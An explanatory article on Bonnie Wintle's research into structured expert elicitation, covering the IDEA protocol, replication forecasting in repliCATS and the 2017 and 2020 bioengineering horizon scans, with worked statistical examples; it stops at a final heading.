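# Bonnie Wintle on expert elicitation and classifying global catastrophic risks

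## Bonnie Wintle's career and how the IDEA protocol works

Bonnie C. Wintle is an Australian environmental scientist who studies how to get reliable judgements out of groups of experts. Her field is structured expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements by fixed, documented steps designed to reduce bias. She helped develop and test one such procedure, the IDEA protocol, and she has also worked on global catastrophic risks, the risks of events that could kill a significant part of the human population. Nearly all of this is joint work. (Brendan A. Wintle, a conservation ecologist at the same university, is a different person.)

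### Career

Wintle trained as a plant ecologist, with a first degree from the University of Melbourne and honours from the University of Tasmania. She has also worked as a cartographer and for a national parks agency, according to her profile at CRASSH, a humanities and social science centre in Cambridge. Her Melbourne doctorate, supervised by Mark Burgman and Fiona Fidler, was on improving expert judgement for environmental decisions. In December 2012 she was at the university's Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis.

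By 2017 she also held a postdoctoral post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER, she did horizon scanning for extreme risks from new technology. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for little-known developments that may matter later. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, directed the work.

After returning to Melbourne, she joined MetaMelb, a group that studies how research is done. QAECO, the University of Melbourne's applied ecology group, lists her interests as meta-research, expert judgement, environmental decisions and horizon scanning. In 2022 she received a university award for repliCATS, a project to predict which published findings will replicate. The university now lists her as Senior Lecturer in Environmental Science.

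### Why unaided expert judgement goes wrong

Decision-makers turn to experts when the data they need do not exist. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues argue in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation*, that how well this works depends a good deal on the task. Chess players and weather forecasters do well because their problems follow regular patterns and they soon learn whether they were right, while someone estimating disease rates decades ahead has neither advantage. In one large test the chapter describes, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected over 80,000 predictions from 284 people who made judgements for a living, on questions such as whether the oil price would be higher, lower or the same on a given date. They did barely better than chance, and those who knew more did worse because they were too sure of themselves.

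Overconfidence of this kind is easy to measure. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges typically contain it half the time or less. If they were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right, the ranges would contain it nine times in ten. Anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled toward a number they have just seen, is just as persistent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a roulette wheel to stop at either 10 or 65 and asked people what percentage of UN countries are in Africa. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%.

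Putting the experts in a room together helps, but it also causes problems. In groupthink, members keep quiet about their doubts to avoid disunity, and the group drifts towards more extreme judgements than its members would make alone. People also defer to seniority and charisma, which are poor guides to accuracy. Burgman, Wintle and others asked specialists, from epidemiologists to frog biologists, to rate one another and then answer factual questions within their own fields. The people with the highest standing were no more accurate than the rest.

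Vague wording is another problem, because one expert may use "very unlikely" for a 10% chance and another for a 30% chance. Wintle has since tested this experimentally. Vague terms also let experts' values influence what should be a factual estimate. An expert can overstate a risk to be cautious, or understate one that could block a development.

The Delphi technique is the older remedy. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues date it to the mid-1940s. McKiernan's *Delphi technique* (2007) places "Project Delphi" in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute founded in 1946. The later date looks more likely. In a traditional Delphi, the experts never meet. Each sends a facilitator an estimate, usually with written reasons. The facilitator circulates all the answers without names, and the experts revise their own. This cycle repeats two or three times, until the answers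 settle or the experts agree as closely as the organisers want. The group's answer is usually the mean or median of the last round.

Anonymity makes it hard to defer to a senior colleague, and the written reasons let experts learn from each other. In an experiment with 227 people, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong found that Delphi groups' final answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates. But because the experts have so little contact, two who have read the question differently may never find out.

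### The IDEA protocol, step by step

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a modified version of the Delphi method, with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates and a prescribed way of asking for numbers. It began with requests from the Australian Government for help with biosecurity, which means keeping out pests and diseases. Researchers spent about ten years testing its steps separately in public health, ecology and conservation, and later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence.

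The fullest instructions are in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), by Victoria Hemming, Burgman and colleagues. Hemming led the writing, and Wintle, Burgman, Anca Hanea and Marissa McBride reviewed it and gave advice from their own experience of running elicitations.

The organisers first recruit a group, whose members need only be able to understand the questions. Credentials do not predict who will judge well, so the guide recommends variety in age, gender, culture, training and specialism as a proxy for varied ways of thinking. It suggests aiming for 10 to 20 people, while Wintle and her 2022 co-authors suggest 8 to 12, which leaves room for a few to drop out. With fewer than about five people, a single odd answer can swing the result, and beyond about nine, each extra person adds little. In one study by Hemming and others, pooling all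 58 participants into a "supergroup" did no better than the average small group.

Preparation, including writing the questions, can take from two weeks to four months. Each question has to concern a fact that someone could in principle check, not what anyone ought to do, and it has to specify the time, place and units. At least two subject experts, ideally from outside the group, review the drafts. The guide also recommends holding back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it.

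The organisers then hold an introductory meeting, where they explain the method and admit that many participants will be sceptical of it. Next, the experts investigate, and each submits a private first estimate. They may consult any source and talk to anyone except one another. In a remote exercise they get about two weeks.

The analyst corrects obvious slips, such as tonnes entered for kilograms, and plots everyone's answers on one graph under codenames. The group then discusses the answers while looking at the graph. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and check whether people have read the question in the same way, and they don't have to agree.

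Some experimental evidence supports not seeking consensus. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study by Tom Postmes and others in which groups had to pick the best job candidate from scattered information. Before discussion, only 11% of members chose correctly. Afterwards, the figure was 67% in groups that had just practised arguing and 22% in groups that had just practised agreeing. However, a study of 211 teams found that discussion improved accuracy only where the more accurate members were already the more confident ones.

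Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these using a mathematical rule, a step called aggregation. In one example from the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on Rib Reef, part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining expert's figure was so high that the group mean was 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. The example shows discussion in a favorable light, but it also shows how much one extreme estimate can distort a mean, since the first-round median would have been no higher than 0.50.

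### How to ask for a number

For quantities, IDEA uses a four-step format. The expert answers, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The minimum confidence is 50% because a lower figure would imply that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range they have just given, which people rarely mean. If someone gives 70% confidence on ten similar questions, their ranges should contain the truth in seven of them.

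The four-step format comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who did not include Wintle. They tested it with 79 epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists in three small studies. Intervals meant to contain the true value 80% of the time contained it 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the format did better than a version that fixed the confidence level in advance, although the margin of error ranges from almost no benefit to a very large one.

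A likely reason for the gain is that people draw intervals of about the same width whether they are asked for 50% or 90% confidence. So it makes sense to let them choose their own interval, ask how confident they are in it, and widen it afterwards. People also seem to judge other people's intervals better than their own. In an unpublished experiment with 111 participants across four replications, Aidan Lyon, Fidler, Wintle and Burgman found that overconfidence was about 7 percentage points lower when people rated someone else's interval.

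One-off events need a different format. In *The Intelligence Game* (2012), Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues used three steps for questions such as whether Australia would formally transfer uranium to India by a given date. The expert first thinks of reasons why the event is likely and gives their highest estimate of its probability, then thinks of reasons why it is unlikely and gives their lowest estimate, and finally weighs the evidence and gives a best guess.

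There is no confidence question here because the answer is already a degree of belief. Asking how sure someone is of their 30% means asking for the probability of a probability, which is hard to give and even harder to check. An interval for the number of starfish can be checked against the actual count, but whether or not the uranium is transferred, the outcome doesn't reveal whether the "true" chance lay between 20% and 40%. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, therefore recommend using only the best guess in later calculations about one-off events, which leaves the bounds as an aid to the expert's thinking.

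In both formats, participants give their bounds before their best guess. This order is meant to reduce anchoring, because people who start with a single figure tend to add and subtract something like 10% and call that their range. Starting at the extremes should also make them look for evidence on both sides. The words "plausible" and "realistic" discourage useless bounds such as 0% and 100%.

The argument is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Hanea and colleagues, two of whom helped write the IDEA guide, say the intuition that bounds improve best guesses about one-off events has not been tested enough. In online experiments that varied only the order of the questions, putting the bounds first improved the best guesses of members of the public slightly at most, and made no detectable difference to the width or accuracy of their intervals.

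### Putting the answers together

Experts who choose their own confidence levels produce intervals that nobody can compare directly. The analyst therefore rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. Write B for the best guess, L and U for the lower and upper bounds, C for the expert's stated confidence and S for the common level. The rule that Hemming and colleagues give is:

- new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C
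- new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 50, bounds of 40 and 70, and 60% confidence in that interval. To stretch the interval to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 10 to 15 and the upper from 20 to 30, so the new interval runs from 35 to 80, and the best guess stays at 50. If a new bound is impossible, such as a probability below zero, the analyst sets it to the nearest possible value.

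If two more invented experts join the first and all three get equal weight, the group's lower bound, best guess and upper bound are each the average of the three experts' figures.

| Expert | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Stated confidence | Interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 70 | 60% | 35 to 80 |
| B | 45 | 60 | 75 | 75% | 42 to 78 |
| C | 31 | 40 | 52 | 90% | 31 to 52 |
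| Group | | 50 | | | 36 to 70 |

The stretching rule is crude. If an expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, going from 60% to 90% confidence would nearly double the width of the interval, but the linear rule widens it by only half. The guide defends the rule on practical grounds. The rule is first used to draw a graph for discussion, more complex methods barely change the graph, and an expert who dislikes the stretched interval can change it in the second round.

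Averaging the bounds is more contentious. If two experts give intervals of 0 to 10 and 90 to 100, the average is 45 to 55, a range that neither of them believes. The guide acknowledges large studies in which this method performed poorly compared with fitting a full probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining those. It keeps the method because it is quick and participants understand it, and asks organisers to publish the individual estimates beside the group figure.

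They also acknowledge that the standard protocol yields only a best guess with bounds, not a full probability distribution, and doesn't specify whether "best guess" means the expert's mean, median or most likely value. One can fit a curve to the three numbers, but there was no standard way to do this when the guide appeared. Experts also get tired, so the guide suggests no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Remote exercises are cheaper and can include more questions, but people may lose interest.

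The whole procedure may be too much for everyday decisions, so Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues offer a simpler version. Everyone scores privately before anyone states a view, the group discusses the reasons for high and low scores, everyone scores again, and the organiser takes the median.

### Equal weights or earned weights

Equal weighting gives the best and worst judges in a group the same weight. The main alternative is the mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model, in which experts also answer test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts who score well on the test questions count for more in the final average. The Classical Model also typically takes only one estimate from each expert, with no feedback.

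The evidence so far favors weighting experts by their performance on test questions. In Abigail Colson and Cooke's review of 73 applications of the Classical Model, performance weights beat equal weights in 74% of them. In the other quarter or so, the considerable extra work brought no improvement. Good test questions are hard to find, they take up the experts' limited time, and they help only if skill on them carries over to the questions that matter. Hanea and colleagues nonetheless regard validation as nearly impossible without them. That seems right, because when the real answer will not be known for decades, test questions are the only way to check whether an expert's 90% confidence is reliable.

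The two methods can be combined. Several recent IDEA exercises have kept the discussion and the second estimate, then weighted the experts using Cooke's method. It is still unclear which full protocol works best. When Hanea and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA, the Classical Model and SHELF, a third protocol in which experts reach a shared answer through discussion.

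## Tests of the method: probability words, forecasts and replications

The IDEA protocol asks experts for percentages, even though many of them would rather say "likely" or "very unlikely". Because people interpret such words differently, US intelligence agencies have a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that assigns a percentage range to each of seven phrases. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, and "likely" means 55–80%. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether readers understand the phrases as intended, and whether showing readers the ranges helps.

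The 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating, and gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. Some saw the official probability range in brackets after the phrase, some could see it by moving the mouse over the phrase, some had a link to the full table, and some got no ranges.

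The main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, calculated as the width they share divided by the total width they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) out of 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is about 53%. Ranges that don't meet get a negative score.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
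|---|---|---|
| No ranges | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over did poorly partly because fewer than half of the people offered either one used it. Those who did looked up only some of the phrases, and their overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the mouse-over. Wintle and colleagues therefore recommend printing the numbers beside the words.

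The overlap was only 66%, even with the answer printed in the sentence, partly because of how overlap was measured. A reader who sees "5–20%" and answers 10–15% scores 33%, although the whole answer lies inside the official range. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin later reanalysed the data with a measure that gives this reader full marks. Agreement rose, but the format made the same difference as before.

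Other experiments had similar results. David Budescu and others had already found that brackets helped with phrases from climate reports, including in samples from 24 countries. A later experiment with about 1,200 Canadians and Americans, using NATO's scheme, also tested numbers alone, which worked as well as words and numbers together. Readers given only the words gave a median of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen a table of the terms moments earlier. Many had answered exactly 50%, perhaps meaning "don't know". When the researchers excluded them, the medians fell inside the official ranges.

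Probability words are easier to produce than numbers, and it is reasonable to worry that a figure like 70% can suggest a calculation that nobody did. A numerical range addresses that worry better than a vague word does, because "50–80%" is openly imprecise and everyone reads the same limits. Some of the resistance to numbers may be habit. Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside their words from 2004 to 2011, and reported that they objected at first and then got used to it. Vague forecasts may also appeal to forecasters partly because they are hard to prove wrong.

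### Scoring forecasts

Numerical forecasts can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, averaged over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so that score is a baseline for comparison.

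The first test of the whole IDEA protocol was a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, run by IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence community. Five research teams competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military events, and the rules required them to be scored with the Brier score. Wintle and others ran groups in Australia and the United States for one of the teams, with three to five questions a month. In one analysis of IDEA forecasts, the protocol's developers found that three quarters of the Brier scores improved after discussion. The Good Judgment Project, a rival team, also found that people who debated the evidence in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone.

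These results favour discussion, but people can also learn from each other through a prediction market. They trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. IDEA and markets are easier to compare in Wintle's later work on scientific findings.

### repliCATS

A finding replicates if it holds up when researchers repeat the study, usually with new data. Replications are slow and expensive, so good forecasts of their results could show which findings most need replicating. In 2019 the Melbourne group began using IDEA to make these forecasts, in a project called repliCATS (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science). The US military research agency DARPA paid for it as part of a programme called SCORE.

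DARPA wanted automated tools to rate the credibility of social science claims, and the repliCATS forecasts gave it a human benchmark for those tools. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants assessed 3,000 claims from 62 journals in 18 months, then another 900 claims and 200 whole papers.

On the project's online platform, each participant sees a summary of a claim with its main statistics, the abstract and a link to the paper. They estimate the probability that a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and type in their reasons. As usual in IDEA, they then hold a discussion, in person or by online chat, and make a second estimate.

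Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested this process on 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. They held a two-day workshop in Rotterdam in July 2019, where participants worked in five groups of five. Every group assessed all the claims, spending about half an hour on each one. Nearly all the participants worked in psychology, and most were graduate students or early in their careers.

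The average of everyone's estimates fell on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Fraser and colleagues also report 84%, but from the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. They also report an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen claim that replicated would have a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that didn't about 94% of the time. When most claims replicate, a group can get a high percentage right by predicting that all of them will, but doing so wouldn't improve its area under the curve.

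Discussion improved accuracy slightly. Participants' average Brier scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 before discussion, and the mean fell by 0.03 afterwards. Twenty of the 25 participants improved. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 did not change. The written comments suggest that discussion most often helped by clearing up misunderstandings. One participant lowered their estimate from 70% to 50% after learning they had missed a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics.

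### A harder test: COVID-19 preprints

The repliCATS team then tried the method on 100 claims from papers posted online in spring 2020, before peer review, and reported the results in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025). The forecasters were 98 experienced people, mainly graduate students and researchers who had worked with repliCATS before, and 88 "beginners", undergraduates at an American university who received course credit. They worked in groups of four to six and discussed the claims by online chat.

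Independent researchers tried to replicate 35 of the claims. Of these replications, 29 had enough statistical power to be included, and 19 of those succeeded. After discussion, experienced individuals classified 61% of claims correctly and beginners 69%. When the researchers pooled the estimates within each group, the figures were 64% for experienced participants and 66% for beginners.

Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both beginners and experienced participants did better than chance on most measures. But chance is a weak benchmark here, because saying yes to every claim would have been right 19 times out of 29 (66%), and neither kind of group clearly beat that. The forecasts were also weakly correlated with the outcomes (0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants), and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

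A separate team ran a prediction market and surveys on the same claims. It based each claim's opening price on the original paper's p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 80%, those between 0.001 and 0.01 at 40%, and the rest at 30%. The opening prices alone were right for 76% of the claims, while the prices after trading were right for 69%.

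The sample is too small to rank the methods with confidence, since the gap between 76% and 69% is only two of the 29 claims. Still, the reading and discussion brought no visible gain over a quick look at one number.

### Why accuracy varied so much

The table shows the percentage of claims that each method put on the right side of 50%. The first four rows come from earlier replication projects that Wintle and colleagues use for comparison.

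| Claims | Prediction market | Survey | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory economics | 61% | 61% | |
| Psychology, early replication project | 71% | 58% | |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 75% | 67% | |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% | |
| Rotterdam workshop | | | 84% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 69% | 72% | 64–66% |

Accuracy varies more between rows than between methods, which suggests that the choice of claims matters at least as much as how people are asked about them. The Rotterdam claims were relatively favourable because Wintle and her co-authors used only those whose replications had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original. This makes the test fairer, since a small replication can fail by chance, but it also removes many of the cases that forecasters would get wrong.

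In the COVID-19 study, 13 of the 29 replications used existing data. After discussion, experienced groups were right 72% of the time about replications with new data and 54% of the time about those with existing data. The pandemic was also changing quickly, so a link between people's politics and their social distancing could have been real in April 2020 and gone a few months later. A forecaster reading the original paper would have had little way of knowing this.

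Some of the Rotterdam participants may also have known the answers, which were already public. The organisers dropped ten claims that had been in the news and asked anyone confident of a claim's outcome to stay out of its discussion. Even so, 22 of about 1,890 written comments suggested that the writer knew the result, and that count leaves out anyone who knew but didn't write it down. The COVID-19 study was less open to this problem, because the people running the forecasts didn't know the results until they had collected all the estimates.

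The Rotterdam group had two further advantages. They were mostly psychologists judging psychology, and their headline figure averages the judgments of 25 people, while the COVID-19 groups had four to six members each. Forecasters can do much worse on unfamiliar subjects. In a study of preclinical cancer research, experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five replications succeeded.

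The Rotterdam sample was also small. If its 25 claims were a random draw from a larger pool, 21 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 64% to 95%. The gap between 84% and the COVID-19 results could therefore be partly luck.

### Do expertise and discussion help?

The usual signs of expertise predicted accuracy poorly. In Rotterdam, education and number of publications made no detectable difference. People who had preregistered a study (published their plan before collecting data) were more accurate, and those who did well on a statistics quiz were slightly more accurate. With 25 people and many comparisons, some such links will turn up by chance. In the larger COVID-19 study, neither preregistration experience nor overall quiz scores predicted accuracy.

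The undergraduates in that study also did about as well as people with far more training, which agrees with the earlier finding that professional standing is a poor guide to who will judge well. However, Marcoci and colleagues note that the experienced participants weren't specialists in most of the topics, which included COVID-19 humour in Italy. The study therefore tested general experience of judging research and doesn't show whether an epidemiologist forecasts epidemiology better than an undergraduate does.

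The evidence on discussion is better, but mixed. Discussion helped most people in Rotterdam, and in an earlier IDEA exercise on environmental risks, individuals moved towards the correct answer 67% of the time. In the COVID-19 study, discussion raised the beginner groups' accuracy from 59% to 66%, while the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 69% to 64%. Beginners also changed their estimates by about five points more than experienced participants did. In Rotterdam, the people who rated their own expertise lowest improved the most. So discussion may mainly help people who know less catch up, which would make it less useful in a well-informed group.

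The Rotterdam participants who changed their estimates most ended up the most accurate. Some of the repliCATS team's rules for combining answers already gave extra weight to people who were open to changing their minds or who offered a wider range of reasons. Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, evaluated these and other rules on repliCATS data and two sets of forecasts from an IARPA programme.

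### SCORE's results and machine forecasts

SCORE's replications of 274 effects from business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology now allow a much larger test. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a project across the same six fields in which roughly half the claims replicated, with effects less than half as large as the originals on average. A replication rate near 50% is useful for testing forecasters because they can't score well by predicting that every claim will replicate.

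The replications are an imperfect standard for scoring the forecasts, though. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) studied the methods SCORE used to decide whether an effect had replicated. At typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to tell. Some forecasts scored as wrong may therefore be right.

The automated tools that DARPA wanted have made uneven progress. In August 2026, Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reported on a public competition run by the American non-profit Center for Open Science. None of the ten teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, which used 132 claims. All 15 teams did in the second round, which used 130 claims, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which used 41 claims about health behaviour.

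Claims that the third-round models rated highly were still more likely to replicate. Of those rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. The models' larger problem was probably calibration, since the claims they gave the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted. Every Rotterdam participant had a Brier score below 0.25 after discussion, but this doesn't show that people predict replication better than the models, because the Rotterdam claims were different and probably easier.

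An experiment in April 2023 made a fairer comparison by giving people and machines the same claims. In it, 97 researchers and a set of trained software agents traded in prediction markets on 30 SCORE replications. Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) write in their review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, that markets mixing people and agents did at least as well as markets of agents alone. But each field contributed only five claims, and the agents are more than three years old.

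## The bioengineering horizon scans of 2017 and 2020

The forecasting tests began with questions that somebody had already chosen. A horizon scan comes earlier, when nobody is sure which developments to ask about. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which follows a known issue to see whether it is growing.

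Software can do much of the searching. The chapter describes IBIS, a system that gathers news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases for registered users to sort. IBIS picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. In response, the Australian government changed its policy to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. But keyword searches require some idea of what to look for, and they miss unpublished work. People can fill those gaps, although they take longer and bring their own biases.

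The scans Wintle has helped run relied on people. One, on the future of the illegal wildlife trade, took suggestions through an open online call, and two, on bioengineering (applying engineering ideas to living things), used invited groups.

### From 70 issues to 20

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017) reported the first bioengineering scan, which Wintle and Christian Boehm led. They used a procedure that Sutherland had developed. Like IDEA, the procedure has two rounds of private scoring with a discussion in between.

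The 27 participants were all based in the UK or the US, and their expertise ranged from natural science to security and policy. After asking colleagues for ideas, each participant submitted two to five issues that could substantially affect society.

The organisers wanted issues of similar breadth, because a broad topic tends to outscore the narrower ones it contains. They circulated an example topic at five levels of detail. Level 1 was all research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which is too vague to guide a decision. Level 5 was a single symposium about pausing one type of this research. The organisers asked participants to aim for level 3, which was the changing regulation of that type.

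Merging duplicates left 70 issues. Participants saw them without the proposers' names and scored each from 1 to 1,000 for "suitability", a combination of plausibility, novelty and potential impact over roughly the next 20 years. They also marked the issues they had already heard of.

A single score is quick to give but hides the reasons for it. One person may give 600 to a likely but familiar development, and another may give 600 to a surprising but unlikely one. The organisers of the 2020 scan considered scoring the three qualities separately, but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. They also decided not to ask experts how uncertain they were, because experts judge this poorly. That reason is odd coming from users of IDEA, which asks for ranges and confidence levels to deal with this problem. A better reason would have been that "suitability" has no true value for a range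 to contain.

People use a 1,000-point scale differently, so the organisers converted each person's scores to z-scores before averaging them. A z-score is the score minus that person's mean, divided by that person's standard deviation, which measures how spread out their scores are. Suppose two raters score three issues:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's scores | 900 | 800 | 700 |
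| Rater B's scores | 300 | 500 | 100 |
| Average score | 600 | 650 | 400 |
| Rater A's z-scores | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rater B's z-scores | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average z-score | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Rater A has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 100, while rater B has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 200. Issue 2 has the highest average score, but only because B spreads the scores twice as widely as A. The z-scores give both raters equal influence, and the first two issues tie.

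The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and let participants keep any that were about to be cut, which produced a shortlist of 34. Two or three people then investigated each issue. They usually hadn't proposed the issue and weren't experts in it, so the discussion would include newcomers who had looked at the evidence as well as people who knew the subject.

At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed each issue and then privately scored them all again. It merged one of the top 20 issues into another, which made room for the issue ranked 21st. It then voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside bioengineering, with a slightly lower-ranked issue.

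The final 20 had such similar scores that Wintle and colleagues did not rank them. Instead, they grouped the issues by when each might become relevant:

- Within five years (5 issues): these include human genome editing, crops with improved photosynthesis, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.
- In five to ten years (10 issues): these include 3D-printed body parts, vaccines grown in plants, and automated laboratory design, in which AI-based software plans and analyses experiments and technicians or robots carry them out.
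- After more than ten years (5 issues): these include small new producers disrupting the drug market, and "platform" technologies that can be adapted quickly to fight a new disease.

### How much the participants agreed

Averages can hide disagreement, so the team used Kendall's W to measure how similarly people had ranked the issues in the first round. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. It was 0.150, which Wintle and colleagues call "substantial" and highly significant.

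The agreement was statistically significant, but it was not substantial. The paper mentions 210 pairs of raters, which implies 21 raters (21 × 20 / 2 = 210), so the analysis seems to leave out six participants. For m raters, W converts into the average rank correlation between two people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (21 × 0.150 − 1) / 20 ≈ 0.11

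This fits the paper's reported median correlation of 0.112. If 21 people ranked the 70 issues at random, W would average about 0.05 and almost never reach 0.150. Even so, a correlation of 0.11 is weak. Wintle and colleagues add that those who agreed did so "quite strongly", but the correlation for the closest pair was only 0.46.

Individuals agreed only weakly, but averaging their rankings cancels out much of the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard rule for how averaging improves reliability, the average rankings of two separate panels of 21 such people would correlate at about 0.7. The overall order is therefore fairly reliable, but a different panel would probably have put some different issues in the top 20.

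The organisers had also wanted a varied group, so some disagreement was intended. The list leaned towards medical topics, although more participants worked on food, agriculture and the environment than on medicine, so it didn't simply mirror their fields.

### What changed in 2020

Kemp, Adam and colleagues reported the second scan in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. Luke Kemp of CSER led it, and Wintle served on the panel that recruited participants. The 38 participants came from six continents, and half had not taken part in the first scan. They produced 83 issues and shortlisted 41. Only 25 people could attend the October 2019 workshop, and the absences left no one from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia.

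The 2020 scan used a broader definition of bioengineering, so it included electronic probes that mimic neurons and the governance of cognitive enhancement, which the first scan would have excluded. Its 20 final issues also included engineered crops for changing climates, pig organs for human transplants, and the growing influence of philanthropists on research.

The main new step was to use devil's advocates. The organisers asked two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Nobody told the rest of the group who the four were. The first two proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20.

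Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionately successful, since one would expect about one final issue for every two participants. But the two advocates put forward nine issues between them, while the others averaged about two each after merging, so it is fairer to compare success rates per issue. Of the advocates' issues, 44% reached the final list, against about 22% of everyone else's. With so few issues, the advocates would do this well by luck about one time in seven.

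Their issues were hardly newer than the rest, either. On average, 68% of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. The paper lowers the figure to 61% by leaving out the two best-known issues, but leaving out the two best-known of any six would make the others look more novel. It is also hard to tell what effect the two people who argued against the majority had, because there was no workshop without them for comparison.

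### Better judgement or just influence?

Discussion seems to have changed the results a great deal. Of the final 20 issues in 2020, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation shifted people's views.

The figure of 11 is about what a random draw would produce. Of the 41 shortlisted issues, 21 had ranked outside the top 20, so picking 20 at random would include about 10 of them (20 × 21/41). Among the shortlisted issues, first-round rank barely predicted which ones would make the final list.

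Some of that movement may reflect better information. In the first round, people scored 83 short summaries, many on unfamiliar subjects. By the workshop, at least two "cynics" had researched each issue in more depth. But some must be noise, and some may have arisen because 13 people who scored in the first round missed the second.

The rest could be influence. The organisers required an issue's proposer to stay silent until three others had spoken, and they had everyone score in private. These precautions reduce the pressure to conform, but one persuasive speaker could still shift everyone's views in the same direction.

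In a forecasting study, researchers can check whether people moved closer to the truth, as most did in the Rotterdam replication workshop. A scan has no answer to check against. One partial test, which neither scan tried, would be to give the same shortlist to two separate groups. If discussion mainly brings out evidence, the groups' rankings should become more alike. If it mainly spreads the views of the best talkers, the rankings should become less alike.

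### Sackman's criticism of Delphi

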